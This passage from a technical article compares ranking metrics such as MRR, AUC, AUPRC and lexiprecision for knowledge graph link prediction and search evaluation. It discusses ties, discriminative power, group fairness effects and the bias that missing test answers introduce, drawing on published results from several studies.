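On YAGO3-10, a graph of 123,182 entities, HousE and pLogicNet have nearly equal reciprocal rank scores (0.4538 and 0.4535 at α = 1), but their rankings differ greatly. HousE places 190 more correct entities in the first two positions, while pLogicNet places about 900 more in the first hundred.

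Moon and colleagues write that existing metrics consistently favor RNNLogic over RotatE even though RotatE does better at ranks 2 to 100. Their own results contradict this for mean rank, an existing metric. At α = −1, RotatE beats RNNLogic by 0.902 to 0.840 on WN18RR and by 0.984 to 0.972 on FB15k-237.

### How firm these reversals are

Some of the new winners lead by very small margins. On Kinship, a graph of 104 entities, HousE overtakes TuckER at α = −1 by 0.0011, which is about a tenth of one rank. On YAGO3-10, ComplEx takes first place at α = −0.5 by 0.0012. Moon and colleagues average three training runs with different random seeds but don't report how much the runs differ, so readers can't tell whether a fourth run would erase gaps this small.

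A small gap in score can correspond to a large gap in mean rank. At α = −1 on YAGO3-10, a score difference of 0.001 corresponds to 123 places in the mean rank. But a few very bad ranks can also produce such a gap in mean rank, as the earlier comparison of averages showed.

Two tables also give different scores, 0.5562 and 0.5654, for TuckER on YAGO3-10 with α = 1 and equal weights for all queries. TuckER ranks first with either score because it leads by more than 0.08, but the difference between the two scores is twice the gap between third and fifth place on the same graph.

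The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of a model during training, is a more serious problem. At each value of α, Moon and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on the validation data under that metric. The HousE that comes last at α = 1 and the HousE that comes first at α = −1 may therefore have different parameters. This selection method is fair for finding out which model suits a given purpose, but it mixes the effect of scoring the same ranks differently with the effect of selecting a different checkpoint.

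An earlier version of the work, *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (Moon and Ko, 2025), avoids this by scoring the same saved checkpoint of each of four models, its best, at several values of α. On WN18RR, RNNLogic led pLogicNet by 0.482 to 0.474 at α = 1, but pLogicNet led by 0.546 to 0.524 at α = 0.5 and by 0.629 to 0.575 at α = 0.25. The winner therefore changes even when the checkpoints stay the same. (The text says that RNNLogic falls to fourth at α = 0.25, but the scores put it third.) On FB15k-237, TuckER again led at every α tested.

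Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of the noise. At α = 1 on WN18RR, pLogicNet scores 0.474 in the first paper and 0.496 in the second, while RNNLogic stays at about 0.48, so the winner changed even though both papers used MRR. The shift from a 0.06 lead for RNNLogic to a 0.09 lead for HousE is much larger than this, so it is probably real. The order of models within 0.02 of each other is much less certain.

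Moon and Ko recommend α above 1 for medical graphs, because acting on a false fact can be harmful. However, the harm from errors depends on how many predictions someone acts on. For the laboratory that tests 50 compounds at once, α = 2 would give a compound in second place a quarter of the value of one in first, although the laboratory tests both.

### AUC and top-K precision in ordinary networks

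Social networks and protein interaction networks usually have just one type of link, and researchers often evaluate link prediction on them with a single long list. They hide some of the links, score every pair of nodes that is not visibly linked, and sort these pairs by score. The hidden links are the relevant items, so precision@K is the share of the first K pairs that are hidden links.

With a single list, the crossing condition applies to each relevant item in turn. If the i-th hidden link is at rank r, there are r − i false pairs ahead of it, and precision at that point is i/r. For a given i, a smaller r therefore means both fewer false pairs and higher precision. This explains a theorem by Davis and Goadrich that Zhou (2021) cites in *Progresses and Challenges in Link Prediction*. Under the theorem, one method's ROC curve is never below another's if and only if its precision-recall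 curve is never below the other's. AUC and AUPRC, the areas under these curves, can order two methods differently only if the curves cross.

Different metrics often rank the same algorithms differently. In *Inconsistency among evaluation metrics in link prediction*, Bi, Jiao and colleagues (2024) ranked 26 algorithms on 301 networks under different metrics and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ. Of the 21 pairs that seven metrics form, 15 had an average τ between 0.5 and 0.8, including AUC with AUPRC. Without ties, a τ in that range means that two metrics disagree on 10% to 25% of pairs of algorithms. Three metrics that favor the top of the ranking (AUPRC, nDCG and the average of precision over all cut-offs) agreed better with each other, with an average τ of 0.854, or disagreement on about 7% of pairs. Zhou's 2021 review had put the disagreement between AUC and AUPRC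 at about a third, based on a study then in progress.

Random variation could produce low correlations even between metrics that agree in principle. In a simulation by Bi and colleagues, two metrics measure the same thing with independent noise, and the average τ per network settles near 0.49. Averaging each algorithm's position over many networks first cancels out the noise, and τ approaches 1. On the real networks, the same averaging barely changed the correlations, so most of the disagreement comes from the metrics.

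The study's main Precision results, however, are a poor measure of performance at the top of the list, because K is a tenth of all candidate pairs. For example, a network with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 links, 500 of them hidden, has almost 500,000 candidate pairs, so K would be about 50,000. When Bi and colleagues reduced K, Precision agreed more closely with the metrics that give more weight to the top, except at very small K. They also prove that switching to recall, accuracy or several other measures at the same K never changes the order of the algorithms. With K fixed, all of these measures depend only on how many hidden links are in the first K places, which is the height of the curve at a single point.

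Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality*, report larger reversals with a smaller K, equal to the number of hidden links. Three of their methods gave these results on wiki-Vote, a network of 7,066 nodes:

| Method | AUC | Precision@K |
|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | 0.920 | 0.122 |
| Random walk with restart | 0.941 | 0.023 |
| Katz index | 0.946 | 0.147 |

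Resource allocation counts the neighbors that two nodes share and gives less weight to neighbors with many links. Katz and the random walk also use longer paths. Katz beats resource allocation on both metrics, while the random walk has a better AUC than resource allocation but finds fewer than a fifth as many links at the top. The list has about 25 million pairs, so the random walk's AUC of 0.941 means that a hidden link has about 1.5 million false pairs ahead of it on average, compared with about 2 million for resource allocation. The random walk beats resource allocation on AUC because of this difference of half a million places, which doesn't affect which pairs come first.

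Methods that count shared neighbors are weak far down the list, because every pair without a shared neighbor scores zero. Zhang and Zhao replace these zeros with a score based on how central the two nodes are, and multiply the other scores by a factor that grows with centrality. For resource allocation, this raised AUC on six of eight networks, by 0.004 on average over all eight, but lowered Precision@K on seven. Replacing the zeros alone raised AUC slightly more than the full method did, so the loss at the top probably comes from the multiplication, which reorders pairs that already had useful scores. Zhou's review reports a similar pattern on 137 networks. Methods that count paths of three links beat those that count paths of two on AUC, but the two kinds were about equal on Precision.

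Learned models show the same kind of reversal. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) reports the spread over repeated runs, which makes it easier to separate reversals from noise. On Pubmed, a network of citations between papers, the model NBFNet had a higher MRR than the model NCNC (44.7% ± 2.1 against 25.7% ± 4.5) but a lower AUC (98.34% ± 0.02 against 99.14% ± 0.03). Both differences are several times the reported spread. In an extreme case, ranking pairs in a protein network by shortest-path length gave a higher AUC than counting common neighbors (99.1% against 97.2%) but a lower Hits@100 (0 against 27.7%).

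On Cora, a smaller citation network, the models with the best MRR and the best AUC also differ, but the leading model's MRR is 37.8% ± 7.8, and two others are within a percentage point of it. The evaluation compares every true link with the same set of false pairs. If one false pair moves ahead of all the true links, every link that was at rank 1 drops to rank 2 and loses half its reciprocal rank. A top-heavy metric can therefore vary a lot between runs even when there are many test links.

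In *Discriminating abilities of threshold-free evaluation metrics in link prediction*, Zhou (2022) used a simulated model with adjustable noise and also found that precision at a fixed cut-off separates algorithms less well than AUC or AUPRC. Part of the disagreement between AUC and top-K precision may therefore come from uncertainty in the precision scores. This can't explain the disagreement on wiki-Vote, where one method's precision is five times the other's, but it could explain reversals between methods that are nearly equal.

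Some studies report that the choice of metric made little difference. *Domain matters* (2025), which compares 12 algorithms on 740 networks, describes its results under other metrics as consistent with those for AUC. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) reports consistent trends across AUC, AUPRC and nDCG. These reports are compatible with the disagreements above, because a broad pattern, such as a type of method doing better in one domain than in another, can hold under every metric even if a fifth of the individual pairs of algorithms change places. But a claim that a new method beats the previous best one depends on the order of one particular pair of algorithms. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares such a pair on an email network. Multiplying the two nodes' numbers of links performed about as well overall as a method based on learned representations of the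 nodes, but it was clearly better near the top when false node pairs far outnumbered true ones.

Zhou's 2021 review suggests calling one algorithm better than another on a network only if it clearly wins on both AUC and AUPRC. This precaution is sensible but weaker than requiring one algorithm's curve to stay above the other's, since an algorithm can have the larger area on both measures even when the curves cross.

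### Which queries gain

The crossing condition assumes that every query counts equally. Suppose 90 queries concern well-known entities and 10 concern rare ones. Model A ranks the correct entity first on all the well-known ones and tenth on the rare ones, and model B does the reverse. A's curve is never below B's, so A wins under every metric that weights queries equally. But if each rare query counts ten times as much as a well-known one, B has the higher MRR, 0.57 against 0.53.

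PROBE includes such weights. Moon and colleagues multiply two measures of popularity, the share of the graph's facts that involve the entity and the share of that entity's facts that use the relation. They raise the product to the power −β, where β sets how strongly rare cases count. The entity's total number of facts cancels out in the product, so the weight depends only on how many facts the entity has with that relation, apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. A question about a famous person's sports team can count as rare if the graph has hardly any such facts about that person. With β = 0.8, a case that is ten times as rare gets about six times the weight.

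TuckER, which was first on FB15k-237 at every α, loses that place when rare cases count more. With α = 1, the scores are:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.353 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| pLogicNet | 0.324 | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Both scores fall by about two-thirds or more, so the reciprocal ranks on rare cases must be far lower than the overall MRR. Large weights on a few queries also make the average less stable, which is another reason the missing spread over seeds would be useful.

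A focus on the top can favor some groups even when all queries have equal weight. McDermott and colleagues show how this happens when a model scores people from several groups in one list, for example by their risk of a disease. They write AUC and AUPRC in terms of the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that score above a given positive case. AUC is 1 minus the average of this rate over all positive cases. For AUPRC, they divide each rate by the share of all cases that score above that positive case, average the results, multiply by the overall share of negatives, and subtract from 1. The division multiplies the rate by 100 for a positive case with 1% of cases above it, but only by 2 for one in the middle of the list.

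Suppose the condition is common in one group and rare in another, and the model's scores for the second group are accurate probabilities. Most people in the second group then have low scores and rank far down the list. McDermott and colleagues prove that as the condition becomes rarer in the second group, the swap of two wrongly ordered neighbors that would most increase AUPRC becomes almost certain to involve two people from the first group. Every such swap raises AUC by the same amount, so AUC gives no reason to start with either group.

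McDermott and colleagues simulated a condition that affected 5% of one group and 1% of the other. They repeatedly made whichever swap in the ranking improved the chosen metric most. With AUPRC, the ranking improved mainly within the 5% group, while with AUC both groups improved about equally. In a more realistic procedure, they generated 15 random reorderings of nearby cases at each step and kept the one that scored best. Choosing by AUPRC then made the ranking within the 1% group worse than at the start.

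The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public data sets and checked whether those with a better AUPRC also had a larger gap in AUC between groups defined by sex or race. When the condition was much more common in one group, a larger gap was more strongly associated with AUPRC than with overall AUC, but the results were mixed when the groups were more alike. The effect seems to depend on a large difference between groups, as the theorem assumes. It also depends on ranking everyone in one list. If a hospital ranked each group separately and treated the same share of each, a person's place would no longer depend on how common the condition is in other groups.

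## Ties and lost information when systems are already good

Reciprocal rank rewards the step from rank 2 to rank 1 more than any other, but a system that has made this step on a query has nothing left to gain there. The 2021 deep learning track at TREC, which compared search systems on real web queries, shows how quickly a test can run out of room. Its document task had 57 judged queries, and a document counted as relevant even if it offered minimal information. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, list 66 submitted runs. These are the best five by nDCG over the first ten places:

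| Run | nDCG@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| pash_doc_f1 | 0.744 | 0.980 |
| pash_doc_f4 | 0.740 | 0.980 |
| pash_doc_f5 | 0.737 | 0.980 |
| d_f10_mdt53b | 0.726 | 0.988 |
| NLE_D_v1 | 0.722 | 1.000 |

MRR puts the five in the opposite order, with a three-way tie at the bottom. The three tied runs each have an unrounded MRR of 0.9795. With 57 queries, that score is possible only if the first relevant document is at rank 1 for 55 queries, rank 2 for one and rank 3 for another. NLE_D_v1, with a perfect score, therefore ties with each of these runs on 55 queries and beats it on two, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one search engine over another. nDCG@10 still leaves room for improvement because it uses four grades of relevance and all ten places.

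If two systems each rank a relevant item first on 90% of queries, they have the same reciprocal rank on at least 80% of queries, regardless of how they order the remaining items. Under Hits@K, two systems tie on every query where both rank the correct item in the top K or both rank it below the top K.

### How often reciprocal rank ties

Diaz calculates how likely a tie is by chance. Suppose a query has m relevant items among n candidates, and one list has its first relevant item at rank p. A second list places the relevant items at random. It ties with the first list if its own first relevant item is at rank p and the other m − 1 are somewhere in the n − p places below. The probability of this is

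C(n − p, m − 1) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (The printed fraction has m in place of m − 1, but the sentence before it gives the right count.) For ten candidates, the chances are:

| First relevant item at | 1 relevant item | 3 relevant items | 5 relevant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Rank 2 | 10% | 23% | 28% |
| Rank 5 | 10% | 8% | 2% |

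With one relevant item, a tie is equally likely at every rank. With several, ties concentrate at the top, where good systems are.

At rank 1 the formula reduces to m/n, which is tiny in a real collection. With 190 relevant documents among 50,000, it is 0.4%. Real systems tie far more often because they are much better than random. Diaz compared the lists that pairs of systems produced for the same query in 18 search and recommendation collections. Under reciprocal rank, the share of ties ranged from 15.1% on a 2009 web search task to 80.8% on the 2021 document task. It was 44.2% on Robust 2004, a collection of news articles.

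The share rose every year on the deep learning track's document task, from 68.5% in 2019 to 74.0% in 2020 and 80.8% in 2021. It fell on the passage task, from 56.9% to 50.3% and then 47.4%, so ties do not always increase as the technology improves. The definition of relevance probably matters too. The track's scoring did not count a passage as relevant if it was merely related to the query, and the best MRR on the 2021 passage task was only 0.874.

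*Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) traces the trouble in 2021 to a much larger collection with many more relevant documents. Measures of the first few places could not separate the systems because the maximum score was easy to reach on many queries. Measures of how many relevant documents a system finds were also unreliable, because the assessors ran out of budget before they had seen an adequate sample of those documents. As a provisional remedy, the paper suggests making sure that "relevant" reflects the order in which the organizers want to see the systems ranked. A stricter definition makes the maximum score somewhat harder to reach, but it also changes what the test measures.

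Candidates within one list can also tie. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) attributes many of these ties to low-precision number formats, which round slightly different scores to the same value. It proposes computing only the final scoring step at higher precision, which adds little overhead, and reporting the metric's expected value over all possible orders of the tied candidates. For a top-heavy metric, this expected value differs from the score at the realistic rank, which is the mean of the tied ranks. When the correct entity shares first place with four others, its realistic rank is 3, which gives a reciprocal rank of 0.33, but the average of the five possible reciprocal ranks is 0.46.

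### Why a strong reaction is not discriminative power

A metric's discriminative power, the share of system pairs it separates with statistical significance, is different from its sensitivity to position. Multiplying every reciprocal rank by 100 would increase the metric's sensitivity a hundredfold but not its discriminative power, because the random variation between queries would grow by the same factor.

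A strong reaction at the top can even reduce discriminative power. Take two invented systems and 50 queries with one relevant item each:

| Number of queries | Rank under A | Rank under B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 6 |

A paired t-test divides the average difference between the systems by its standard error, and here a result above about 2.0 counts as significant. The result is 9.3 for plain ranks, 1.0 for nDCG and 0.8 for reciprocal rank. The differences on the first ten queries cancel out in the average, but each is 0.5 in reciprocal rank, 15 times the difference on each of the other forty. They add so much variation that A's consistent lead on those forty is not significant.

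Older search evaluations show the same tendency. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, measured discriminative power on five TREC collections, with these averages:

| Metric | Pairs separated |
|---|---|
| Precision in the first 10 | 58.8% |
| RBP, p = 0.8 | 59.5% |
| RBP, p = 0.95 | 64.7% |
| Average precision, first 1,000 | 68.3% |
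| nDCG, first 1,000 | 70.4% |

Depth mattered more than the formula. On one of the collections, with 129 runs, the best and worst metrics were 4 points apart when all of them covered the first 100 places. Going from 100 places to 10 cost recall 7.3 points, and cost a version of average precision adjusted for query difficulty 5.6. (All of these shares are high partly because the collections include very weak runs, which nearly any metric can tell from strong ones.)

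A metric can also lose information through how it scores the items a reader sees. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) compares metrics that share a model of how far people read but differ in what they count. Those that count the average gain per item were among the best at separating systems, while those that count only the best item seen were generally weak. When relevance is binary, a metric that counts only the best item ignores everything after the first relevant one, as reciprocal rank does, even if its position weights are quite flat.

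Having more relevant items per query helps a metric that uses all of them to distinguish systems, whereas under reciprocal rank it makes ties more likely. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) proposes a metric for queries with several correct items and tests it on 66 pairs of systems. For each pair, the paper draws random samples of queries and records how often the difference between the systems is statistically significant. This share rose with the number of correct items per query for every version of the metric.

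### Breaking ties with the next relevant item

Lexicographic precision, or lexiprecision, is Diaz's proposal for keeping the judgments of reciprocal rank and adding new ones only where it ties. Suppose a query has four relevant items, and two systems rank them as follows:

| Relevant item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 6 | 4 |
| Fourth | 9 | 30 |

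The comparison starts with the first relevant item in each list. Both are at rank 1, so it goes on to the second, and both of those are at rank 2. The third is at rank 6 under A and rank 4 under B, so B wins and the comparison stops before the fourth item, which A ranks 21 places higher. Average precision includes the fourth item and is higher for A (0.74) than for B (0.72).

Lexicographic recall, which Diaz and colleagues designed for the worst-off reader, starts from the other end of the list and would rank A higher. Lexiprecision first compares how well the two lists serve the best-off reader. If the first relevant item serves that reader equally well in both lists, it compares them for the next best-off reader.

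To compare systems over many queries, Diaz needs a size for each win and tries two. The reciprocal variant uses the difference in reciprocal rank at the item that broke the tie, here 1/4 − 1/6, or 0.083. The sign-only variant gives every win a value of 1. The next table shows the effect on ties and on the share of system pairs with a significant difference, under a test that corrects for the large number of comparisons:

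| Collection | Ties: RR | Ties: lexiprecision | Significant: RR | Significant: reciprocal variant | Significant: sign-only variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 documents | 80.8% | 0.23% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| 2020 passages | 50.3% | 2.6% | 28.4% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| Robust 2004 | 44.2% | 0.39% | 23.6% | 27.4% | 27.3% |
| Web 2013 | 31.1% | 0.83% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Web 2014 | 41.9% | 0.64% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
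| BeerAdvocate | 45.7% | 41.7% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 96.2% |

On the 2020 passage task, the reciprocal variant separates 641 of the 1,711 run pairs, compared with 485 for reciprocal rank. On the 2021 document task, the variant removes almost all ties, but more than nine in ten pairs still show no significant difference. Breaking a tie gives a query a winner, but the same system may not win on most queries, and wins decided far down the ranking add very little to the average.

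Many ties need not mean low discriminative power. In BeerAdvocate, a recommendation data set, nearly half of the comparisons tie, but there are 17,564 users, so about 9,500 still separate a typical pair of systems. By comparison, reciprocal rank leaves about 11 queries on the 2021 document task. Lexiprecision breaks few of the ties on BeerAdvocate. It ties only when all relevant items are in the same positions, so most of the remaining ties are presumably cases where neither system recommended anything relevant.

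The sign-only variant separated fewer pairs than reciprocal rank on five of the six web collections and on one of the three news collections. A likely reason is that it gives a one-place lead at the seventh relevant item as much weight as a fifty-place lead at the first. Even the reciprocal variant was slightly behind reciprocal rank on two web collections, although Diaz writes that both variants outperform reciprocal rank.

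Lexiprecision can contradict reciprocal rank over a whole test set, even though it never does so on a single query. NLE_D_v1 leads pash_doc_f1 by a total of 1.17 in reciprocal rank, all of it from two queries. Suppose pash_doc_f1 won eight of the 55 tied queries because its second relevant document was at rank 2 and NLE_D_v1's was at rank 3, and the rest stayed tied. Each win would add 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.167, for a total of about 1.33, which is enough to reverse the result.

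The sign-only variant can also rank systems in a cycle, as majority voting can in elections. Over three queries, A can beat B on two, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two, so no system comes out best. Diaz presents lexiprecision as a way to compare two systems and does not claim it is a metric, so it doesn't fit naturally in a results table with one score per model.

In link prediction, filtering normally leaves one correct entity per query, so lexiprecision cannot break ties. If two models both rank that entity first, there is no second correct item to compare, and flatter metrics such as nDCG and mean rank also tie on that query. Only harder or additional queries can separate the two models. The same applies to search collections with one labelled answer per query, even when other documents would also be correct.

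### Predicting the top from further down

Even for someone who cares only about the top, looking below the first relevant item can also help predict how systems will compare on new queries, since a test set is only a sample. Webber, Moffat and colleagues (2008), in *Precision-at-ten considered redundant*, ranked systems on one random set of queries and checked how well this predicted their ranking on another. Average precision and nDCG predicted it best, and precision at 10 and reciprocal rank predicted it worst. The deeper metrics could predict precision at 10 on the new queries better than precision at 10 on the first set did.

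Precision at 100 can predict which system will have more relevant results in the first ten places on new queries better than precision at 10 does, because ten documents per query are a small sample of what a system can do. Suppose each of system A's first 100 results is relevant with probability 0.55 and each of system B's with probability 0.5, independently of the others. With 50 test queries, A has the higher precision at 10 about 94% of the time and the higher precision at 100 almost always.

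The advantage depends on A being better all the way down the ranking. If A is better only in the first ten places and equal to B after that, precision at 10 is still right 94% of the time, but precision at 100 is right only 69% of the time because the other 90 places add only noise.

For neural search systems, this second case may be closer to the truth. Alex, Hall and Metzler (2022), in *Atomized Search Length*, measure each relevant document by the number of irrelevant ones ahead of it, plus 1, so a perfect score is 1. On the deep learning track's 2020 passage task, they compared the best neural system with the best system based on the keyword method BM25:

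| Average search length | BM25 | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| First ten relevant passages | 51 | 6 |
| All relevant passages | 264 | 215 |

The neural system closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score for the first ten relevant passages, but only 19% for all relevant passages. It ranked more than 750 relevant passages below over 900 irrelevant ones or left them out of its results. As Alex and colleagues note, the track did not reward improvements that far down. The table compares two kinds of system on one set of queries, so it doesn't test prediction. But it suggests that a system can do well at the top of a ranking and poorly further down, whereas the 2008 result depends on quality at the two levels being correlated.

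Some of Diaz's experiments are more favorable to lexiprecision, including those on the deep learning track, where about three-quarters of the runs in 2021 used pre-trained neural models. Diaz took pairs of lists that reciprocal rank could separate, hid the first relevant item in each, and applied lexiprecision to the rest. On the deep learning collections, it picked the list whose hidden item ranked higher in 84% to 93% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three recommendation collections, the figure was 59% to 79%. Part of this success is guaranteed by the ordering, since a list whose first relevant item is at rank 20 must have all its other relevant items at rank 21 or worse.

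Diaz also removed queries at random and checked whether comparisons on the remaining ones matched the order of the systems by MRR on the full set. The reciprocal variant matched that order as well as reciprocal rank did, or slightly better, while the sign-only variant did worse. Reciprocal rank had an advantage in this test because the target order came from its own average over a set that included the remaining queries.

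The same question comes up when a metric is the training target for a ranking model. A model trained for precision at 10 learns nothing from a swap within the first ten places, or from a relevant document that moves from rank 90 to rank 11. On another query, a similar document might be close to the boundary, and the model would then leave it out of the top ten because of what it failed to learn. Experiments disagreed about which target works best. In some, training for average precision gave better precision at 10 on new queries than training for precision at 10 did, mainly when training data were scarce. In others, the best target was the metric used in the final test, provided there was enough data.

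### Extra power to measure what?

Discriminative power is of little use if it comes from differences that no reader sees. In the invented example with 50 queries, plain ranks separate systems A and B decisively, but only because of a step from rank 6 to rank 5. People who stop after the first result would find the two systems equally good, so for them the lack of a significant difference under reciprocal rank is correct. Webber and colleagues illustrate the general point with a metric that ranks systems by name. It would give the same order on every set of queries and separate every pair without measuring anything about search.

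A deep metric can help researchers choose the system with better top results, even if nobody values what it measures for its own sake. A researcher can test this without studying readers by using each metric to choose between systems on half of the queries, then comparing the systems' top results on the other half. If the deep metric leads to the better choice more often than the top-heavy one, its extra power is useful for this purpose. The 2008 result passed a test of this kind, but with systems that predate neural search, so the test needs repeating on the systems being compared.

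Alex and colleagues go further and defend improvements far down the ranking because they may help future systems. If a new method moves one relevant document from rank 30 to rank 2 and another from rank 1,000 to rank 500, today's users notice only the first. The second may help a later system rank that document high enough for users to see, or matter to a program that summarizes hundreds of documents. They also reanalyzed 76 TREC tasks and found that replacing MRR with the average search length of the first relevant document reordered the systems heavily, with Kendall's τ between the two orderings typically from 0.3 to 0.7.

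They suggest that with such a metric the field might have found a successor to BM25 earlier. The reordering shows that researchers would have favored different systems, but not that those systems would have led to a successor. That would require evidence that methods chosen in one year for improving results far down the ranking led to better first pages of results in later years.

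## When correct answers are missing from the test data

Filtering leaves unlisted correct answers among the candidates. If a model ranks one of them above a listed answer, the listed answer drops a place and the model scores lower for a correct prediction. Good models rank correct answers near the top whether or not they are listed, so these drops occur where a top-heavy metric is most sensitive.

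Moon and colleagues give an example from YAGO3-10. In a query for places in Quebec, the model ComplEx ranked the town of Rosemère 146th. Filtering removed 137 higher-ranked places that the dataset lists as correct, which moved Rosemère to 9th. Seven of the eight candidates still ahead of it are also in Quebec but not listed, so its rank should be 2nd. Its reciprocal rank is 0.007 without filtering, 0.11 with filtering and 0.5 when those seven are also removed.

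Yang and colleagues trained BetaE, a model that answers queries over a knowledge graph, on FB15k-237 and asked it which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test data list two answers. Checking the model's first 30 predictions by hand turned up six more:

| Sport | Listed in the test data | Rank as reported | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| Sailing | Yes | 5 | 1 |
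| Water polo | No | 1 | 1 |
| Boxing | No | 2 | 1 |
| Dressage | No | 3 | 1 |
| Show jumping | No | 4 | 1 |
| Canoe sprint | No | 7 | 3 |
| Cycling | No | 9 | 4 |

The reported MRR is 20% because both listed answers are at rank 5. The MRR over all eight answers, with corrected ranks, is 82%. Hits@3 rises from 0% to 88%, while Hits@10 is 100% in both cases because the missing answers did not push either listed answer out of the top ten.

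Missing correct answers distort comparisons between models because they lower the scores of stronger models by a larger proportion. If every model's score fell by the same proportion, the comparison would not be harmed.

### Why the score flattens as models improve

In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, a query has N correct answers outside the training data, and each is missing from the test data with probability β. A model of strength ℓ identifies each answer with probability ℓ. It ranks the answers it has identified above everything else, in random order.

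Take a listed answer that the model has identified, and suppose it has also identified m unlisted ones. Filtering removes the other listed answers, so this one is equally likely to be at any rank from 1 to m + 1. Its expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m + 1))/(m + 1), which is 1 for m = 0, 0.75 for m = 1 and 0.21 for m = 15. Averaging over m, and counting answers the model fails to identify as practically 0, gives

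expected MRR ≈ (ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1)).

With complete data, the expected MRR would be about equal to the model's strength ℓ. With β = 0.35 and N = 43, a perfect model scores about 0.22, a model of strength 0.7 scores 0.19, and one of strength 0.5 scores 0.17. A stronger model finds more of the listed answers, but it also ranks more unlisted correct answers near the top, which pushes the listed ones down, so the two effects nearly cancel.

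The size of the effect depends heavily on N. With ten answers per query instead of 43, the perfect model would score 0.51 and the model of strength 0.7 would score 0.42. If a query has only one correct answer, no unlisted answer can displace it.

When expected scores are this close, chance can easily reverse their order. For the case with 43 answers, Yang and colleagues calculate that ordering two models near strength 0.7 with a 5% risk of error requires 1,140 queries if the strengths differ by 0.05, and 28,500 if they differ by 0.01. However, their printed formula and inputs give 1,860 and 46,500, and the published numbers correspond to a risk of about 10%. The test set of FB15k-237 has 20,466 facts, which make at most 40,932 queries, fewer than the 46,500 required for a difference of 0.01.

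These requirements are probably too high for a real comparison. The formula treats the two models' scores as independent, but both models answer the same queries with the same answers missing, so part of the random variation cancels out.

The same assumptions also give expected scores for other metrics. For 14,500 candidates, about as many as in FB15k-237, they are:

| Metric | Complete data, ℓ = 1 | Complete data, ℓ = 0.7 | 35% missing, ℓ = 1 | 35% missing, ℓ = 0.7 | Share of the gap that remains |
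|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 8% |
| Hits@10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 16% |
| log-MRR | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 20% |
| p-MRR, p = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 26% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | nearly all |

AUC loses almost nothing, because a drop of fifteen places is trivial among 14,500 candidates. It would need only about 25 queries for a comparison that takes 1,860 with MRR. But this advantage depends on the assumption that a model either identifies an answer or ranks it at random. Under this assumption, the two models differ mainly in how many answers they rank at random, which is what AUC measures best. Real models also differ far down the list for reasons that have little to do with how many answers they can find.

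### When the missing facts are not random

We have assumed so far that a model is as likely to find a missing answer as a listed one, but this may not hold if people helped complete the graph by adding facts that earlier models proposed. The facts still missing would then tend to be ones that such models overlook. A new kind of model that ranks these facts highly gets no credit for them, and its listed answers rank lower as a result.

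Yang and colleagues describe this with a correlation ρ between a fact being missing and the model predicting it. If ℓ₁ is the model's success rate on missing answers and ℓ₂ its rate on listed ones, the formula becomes

expected MRR ≈ (ℓ₂/ℓ₁) × (ln ℓ₁ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1)).

Compare two models, again with β = 0.35 and N = 43:

| | Finds of missing answers | Finds of listed answers | Finds overall | Expected MRR |
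|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ρ = 0.2) | 82% | 63% | 70% | 0.156 |
| Model B (ρ = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.171 |

A is better on both kinds of answer, but B has the higher expected MRR. Adding queries only brings each model's average closer to its expected value, which makes the wrong result more certain.

A flatter metric can help. The expected average of 1/√r is 0.29 for A and 0.28 for B, which narrowly puts them in the right order. No metric helps if the better model is worse on the listed answers. A model that finds 90% of the missing answers and 45% of the listed ones finds 61% overall, but it looks weaker than B in a test that contains only listed answers.

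### An artificial graph with nothing missing

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues needed a graph in which every true fact is known. They generated 20 family trees and used a logic program to derive every relation in them, such as aunt, nephew and cousin. The resulting graph has 6,004 entities, 23 relations and 192,532 facts.

They then kept 95%, 85%, 75% or 65% of the facts and used 70% of those for training. As a result, between 15% and 65% of the answers outside the training data were missing from the test. For each percentage of facts kept, they drew 500 queries with at least ten correct answers. They trained 18 versions of RotatE, pRotatE, BetaE and ComplEx with different settings. During training, they repeatedly measured each model on both the incomplete test and the complete one.

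As a model improved on the complete test, its MRR on the incomplete test rose quickly at first and then levelled off, much as expected from the logarithm. The curves were flatter when more facts were missing. With 75% of the facts kept, checkpoints from a stretch of one RotatE model's training had a higher MRR than a particular pRotatE checkpoint on the complete test but a lower MRR on the incomplete test.

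A second version chose which facts to hide based on the predictions of one of the ComplEx models. The other models' curves moved further apart, so the same reported MRR could correspond to a wider range of true performance.

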